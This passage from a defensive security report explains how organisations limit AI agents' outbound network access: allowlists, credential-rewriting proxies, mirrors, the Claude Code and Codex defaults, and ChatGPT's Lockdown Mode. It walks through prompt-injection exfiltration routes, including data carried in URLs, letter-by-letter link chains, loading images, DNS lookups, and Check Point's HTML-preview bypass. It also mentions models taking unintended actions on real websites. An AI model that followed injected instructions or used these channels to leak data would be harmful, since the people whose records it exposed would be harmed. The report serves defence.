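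PromptArmor recommends that anyone allowing a domain first ask whether outsiders can create their own addresses under it, whether an agent could write to it with someone else's key, and whether it accepts submissions that an attacker could read. The answers can change when a service adds a feature, so whoever renews an allowlist entry should ask again.

### Narrower permissions and their limits

The simplest fix is to replace a wildcard with an exact hostname. If the benefits agency keeps scanned letters in one Amazon storage area, it can allow that area's hostname and block every other customer's. This works only when each customer has a separate hostname. All of Anthropic's API customers use `api.anthropic.com`, so an exact hostname would not have stopped the Cowork theft.

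#### Read-only requests

An organisation can also limit an agent to the HTTP methods meant for reading. This would block the ordinary ways of uploading a file or publishing a package, but data can still leave in the URL of a read request, as it did from Superhuman.

In July 2026, Willison reported a leak like the one in ZombieAgent, in which the choice of ready-made addresses reveals the data. Ayush Paul had got Claude's web-fetching tool to leak a user's name, home city and employer by following a series of links, each standing for a letter. Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from following links inside pages it had fetched.

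A method filter also has to decrypt the traffic. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that the read-only mode in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, disables one type of connection because the proxy can't inspect it.

#### Binding traffic to an account

When all users of a service share a hostname, the most direct remedy is to control the credential. A proxy removes any credential the agent put in the request and adds the organisation's own, so the agent's uploads go to the organisation's account. Cowork uses a variant in which the proxy rejects a foreign credential instead of replacing it.

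The proxy must remove any other credentials as well as add the organisation's key. Otherwise, if a request already carries an attacker's key in another header or in the address, the service may use that key instead. *Codex CLI MITM Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a feature of Codex's proxy that can match requests by path and header and strip headers before forwarding them, so an organisation could build this protection itself. The organisation would have to decrypt the traffic and write separate rules for each service, because services accept credentials in different places.

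Some proxies restrict the agent to particular resources within an account. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a dedicated proxy handles its GitHub traffic and keeps the user's real credential outside the VM. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, the proxy blocks GitHub API requests for any project that the user hasn't attached to the session. The agent therefore can't reach an attacker's project through the API, though it could still expose data by adding it to an attached public project.

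Tenant restrictions move the check to the service. The organisation's proxy adds a header that lists the accounts its staff may use, and the service blocks sign-ins to any other account. This avoids writing rules for every kind of credential, but it works only if the service supports it. The proxy still has to decrypt the traffic to add the header. Tenant restrictions also can't stop a submission that requires no sign-in, such as a response to a public form.

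Data sent to the right account can still leak from it. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which is unrelated to Claude Cowork, could email its own user without approval. In May 2026, researchers showed that when the user opened such an email, images in it could send data to an outside server, much as in EchoLeak.

#### Package mirrors

An organisation whose agents need a package registry can run a mirror, an internal copy they download packages from. The agents then don't need to contact the public registry, and an attacker can't collect anything published to the mirror. The agents should have read-only access to it. Someone has to keep the mirror up to date, and it may still copy malicious packages from the public registry.

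A mirror helps only if the organisation also removes the public registry from the allowlist, and most projects use more than one registry. In Claude Science, another Anthropic product, setting up a Python mirror automatically removes the public Python hosts. Anthropic's *Network requirements* states that npm and GitHub stay on the list, and that a member can add a removed host back in the settings.

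#### Separating secrets from outside access

The most thorough remedy is to ensure that no agent can both read secrets and write to outside services. Codex's cloud version does this for passwords and keys. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup script first installs what the project needs, with access to the internet and the stored secrets. The system then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work with no internet access by default. The agent can still read the project's code, so it could leak the code, though not the credentials, if someone turns internet access on.

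The benefits agency could likewise keep its letter-summarising agent off the web and its research agent away from case files. The separation fails if the first agent can write instructions for the second, as the CaMeL team showed by leaking job applicants' details. So staff would have to write the research questions themselves, or ordinary code could pass on an option from a fixed list, such as the name of a benefit.

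### Default settings in Claude Code and Codex

Coding agents need package registries and code hosts more than most other agents, so their default settings show how vendors balance convenience against this risk. The table lists the settings in Anthropic's documentation from October and November 2026 and OpenAI's from May to July.

| Product | Outbound access for the agent's commands by default |
|---|---|
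| Claude Code on the user's computer | The network sandbox is off. Once the user turns it on, the list of allowed domains starts empty, and new domains need approval. |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | Commands can reach a long list of domains, mainly package registries, code hosts and cloud services. |
| Codex on the user's computer | Network access is off. Codex asks for approval to run a command that needs it. |
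| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | Network access is on during setup and off once the agent starts. |

Codex has the safer defaults. Claude Code's cloud list includes npm's registry and `*.amazonaws.com`, two of the entries PromptArmor warns about. It also includes `api.anthropic.com`, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the token check it built for Cowork also protects these sessions. An organisation should ask Anthropic or test this with a second account of its own. A user can remove the whole default list by clearing one checkbox, but commands that install packages will then fail unless the user adds the necessary domains.

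Codex's defaults are also easy to weaken. In the cloud version, a developer who turns on internet access can choose a ready-made list of allowed domains called "Common dependencies". OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists GitHub, npm, `google.com` and `azure.com` among its entries. The developer can limit requests to methods that only read data, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. On a user's own computer, network access and the domain filter are separate settings, so a developer who turns on network access but forgets the filter gives the agent unrestricted access.

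Claude Code's local sandbox has similar gaps. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, so its domain list doesn't restrict the built-in web-fetching tool. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can allow data theft. By default, the sandbox's proxy checks the hostname that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so a program may be able to name a permitted host while connecting to another.

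Administrators can close most of these local gaps with settings that developers can't override. They can require the sandbox, stop Claude Code from starting without it, and allow only domains the organisation has approved. They have less control in the cloud, where Anthropic offers no allowlist that applies to every member's environments. An owner can create a shared environment with a strict list, but members can still create their own with different network settings.

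## Switching outbound features off: ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

A vendor can spare its customers most of the work of maintaining an allowlist by switching off the features that contact outside sites. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode does this. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting in February for enterprise, education, healthcare and teachers' plans. OpenAI extended it in June to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves.

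OpenAI said in the announcement that most users don't need the mode, which it meant for a small group with a lot to lose, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said in June that the mode makes ChatGPT less useful but people at elevated risk should find the trade-off worthwhile.

### What the mode switches off

By default, ChatGPT tries to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then blocks the request or, according to OpenAI, shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Lockdown Mode instead restricts the features that could make such a request. The table follows OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* as it stood in late October 2026.

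| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | Outbound path this closes |
|---|---|---|
| Live web browsing | ChatGPT reads only cached pages, which are stored copies. | A page request whose address carries data |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may leave images out of answers and not fetch them from the web. | An image that loads automatically, as in EchoLeak |
| Deep research | Off | Page visits from OpenAI's servers, as in ShadowLeak |
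| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates a browser | Off | Page visits and submitted forms |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing documents and code | Users can't approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes there. | A web request made by the code |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files for data analysis. | A download request whose address carries data |

On personal and self-serve Business accounts, the mode also blocks live access to connected services, and actions that change something in them, when either conflicts with its protections. Users can still generate images and upload files for ChatGPT to analyse.

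Users can normally approve a connection when their code needs the network, but the Canvas restriction removes that option. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so removing it probably protects people better than a clearer warning would.

Willison (2026) welcomed the mode because its limits are deterministic and don't rely on an AI system, which an attacker might subvert, to decide when they apply. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users against a determined attacker.

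### Why a cached page can't carry a message

Suppose a policy officer at the benefits agency asks ChatGPT how another country assesses disability. One of the pages it reads contains a hidden instruction to open a web address on an attacker's server, with a claimant's name added to the end. With live browsing and no other safeguard, ChatGPT would request that address, and the server would log the name.

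With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can only look for a stored copy of the page. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server receives nothing. The copy may still contain instructions that an attacker planted before OpenAI made it.

This is stricter than OpenAI's default check against a public index, which left a gap that ZombieAgent exploited. When ChatGPT reads stored copies of pages, the attacker can't see which ones it opens.

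The attacker would still receive the address if a failed lookup prompted OpenAI to fetch the missing page later. This can't happen if OpenAI fills the cache independently of users' conversations, as it does with its public index.

Cached browsing makes research less reliable. OpenAI warns that search results may be limited, unavailable or stale. An old copy is good enough for a question about the history of a law, but an officer who needs this month's benefit rates could easily mistake last year's page for the current one.

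### What the mode leaves alone

Lockdown Mode doesn't stop injected text in an uploaded file or a cached page from reaching the model, so a letter containing such text can still cause the model to write a wrong summary.

OpenAI has also become more cautious in its promises. In February it described the mode as "deterministically preventing" outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker, according to Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). On the current help page, OpenAI uses "limiting" instead and adds that it can't guarantee that no data will get out. The newer wording is more accurate, particularly for organisations that use apps, which connect ChatGPT to outside services such as mailboxes and document stores.

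In a managed workspace, where an organisation administers its members' accounts, administrators create a Lockdown Mode role, assign people to it, and choose which apps and actions those people may use. The role's restrictions override permissions from any other role, so an employee can't escape them by joining a more permissive group. However, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn every app off, so an administrator who enables the wrong one can open a route that the mode would otherwise close.

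Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex, which has separate network settings. An agency that puts its developers in the Lockdown Mode role must still restrict Codex's network access.

Personal users can turn the mode off for a single chat. This is convenient for looking up a train time, but people tend to loosen safeguards that slow them down, as many Claude Code users did. The mode also doesn't affect memory, the details ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations. If memory is on, an unprotected chat may be able to draw on something the user said in a protected one. Anyone who works with sensitive material and expects to switch the mode on and off should also turn off memory.

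### Ranking app actions by who can see the result

OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see an action's side effects, meaning the changes it leaves behind. The help page has two levels of risk:

- **High.** This level covers any action in an untrusted app. It also covers changes made through a trusted app when the administrator can't confirm that an attacker won't see them. For example, ChatGPT might post a comment on a public GitHub project. GitHub may be trustworthy, but anyone can read the comment.
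- **Medium.** This level includes changes that only trusted people can see, such as a note that ChatGPT adds to an internal case file. Reading from a trusted app is also at this level, though OpenAI considers it less risky than writing because it leaves nothing behind for an attacker to collect.

There is no low level, presumably because even a harmless-looking read can supply the data that another action sends out.

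Asking who can see the result is more useful than asking whether a company is reputable. The first question would have exposed the Google Forms problem, in which a reputable service delivered private emails to an attacker's form. But the answer can change even if nobody changes ChatGPT's settings. If the agency later lets claimants' solicitors read case files, outsiders may be able to see notes that were previously internal.

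An administrator also has to consider combinations of actions, such as reading a mailbox and posting a public comment. OpenAI lists "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" among the remaining risks.

### An exit that wasn't on the list

In November 2026 the security company Check Point disclosed a way around Lockdown Mode through a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML previews, which display web code as a working page inside the chat. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that previews ran in a sandbox that was supposed to stop them from contacting outside sites without the user's consent. ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed windows to open outside it. Neither the sandbox's restrictions nor Lockdown Mode's applied to a page in such a window.

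The researchers built a malicious GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that anyone can make and share. While the victim chatted with the GPT, it silently sent the messages to the researchers' server. Brinsa (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* that this required no click in the desktop app, but in a browser the victim first had to click inside the preview. Check Point said the flaw could have exposed entire chat histories and uploaded files, but its demonstration covered only messages.

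OpenAI fixed the flaw on its own servers on 18 September, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. Check Point then confirmed that its technique no longer worked. The disclosures mention no attacks on real customers, but they don't establish how long the route was open.

OpenAI had added HTML previews in February, the same month it announced Lockdown Mode, but they weren't on its published list of restricted features. Brinsa compares this with an earlier flaw in the environment where ChatGPT runs code for data analysis, which OpenAI had documented as having no direct internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that a single malicious prompt could leak messages and uploaded files from that environment through DNS lookups, which OpenAI had not blocked. Brinsa argues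 that in both cases the control covered only the outbound channels someone had identified.

This is a weakness in the design, because any feature the vendor forgets to restrict stays on. Under a default-deny network rule, a new feature can't reach an unlisted server until someone permits it. Such a rule might have helped the customer here, because the desktop app opened the window on the user's own computer, so the request would have crossed the customer's network. Few offices restrict staff browsing that tightly, but the benefits agency could do so on the machines its caseworkers use for claimants' letters.

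Check Point's work appears to be the only published independent test of the mode. Check Point found one serious hole, which OpenAI has closed, but didn't measure how often attacks succeed with the mode on and off. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement or help page how many people use the mode, so it is unclear whether people keep it on once they notice which features it turns off.

### What users give up

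A fixed restriction is much simpler to reason about than a list of domains. Nobody has to work out what a wildcard matches, check whether an attacker can open an account on a permitted service, or update the list when a supplier changes its hostname. But the customer can't tailor it. An allowlist would let the agency give its policy team live access to the government's own website and nothing else, whereas Lockdown Mode limits all of ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of pages.

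How much losing these features matters depends on the job. A caseworker who uploads a letter and asks for a summary loses almost nothing, because uploads still work and the task doesn't need the web. The policy team would lose deep research and up-to-date pages, which are probably its main reasons for using ChatGPT. An agent that submits forms on other organisations' websites would be useless. Anthropic accepted a similar loss in October 2026, when it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after its models took unintended actions on real websites, as *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes.

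OpenAI's original description of the intended users therefore seems too narrow. The agency's caseworkers aren't executives or security specialists, but they handle medical records and read strangers' letters all day, and the mode would barely interfere with that work. The current help page describes the intended users as people and organisations that handle sensitive data, which fits the caseworkers better. The agency could put its caseworkers in the Lockdown Mode role with no apps enabled, and let the policy team use ordinary ChatGPT from accounts with no connection to case files.
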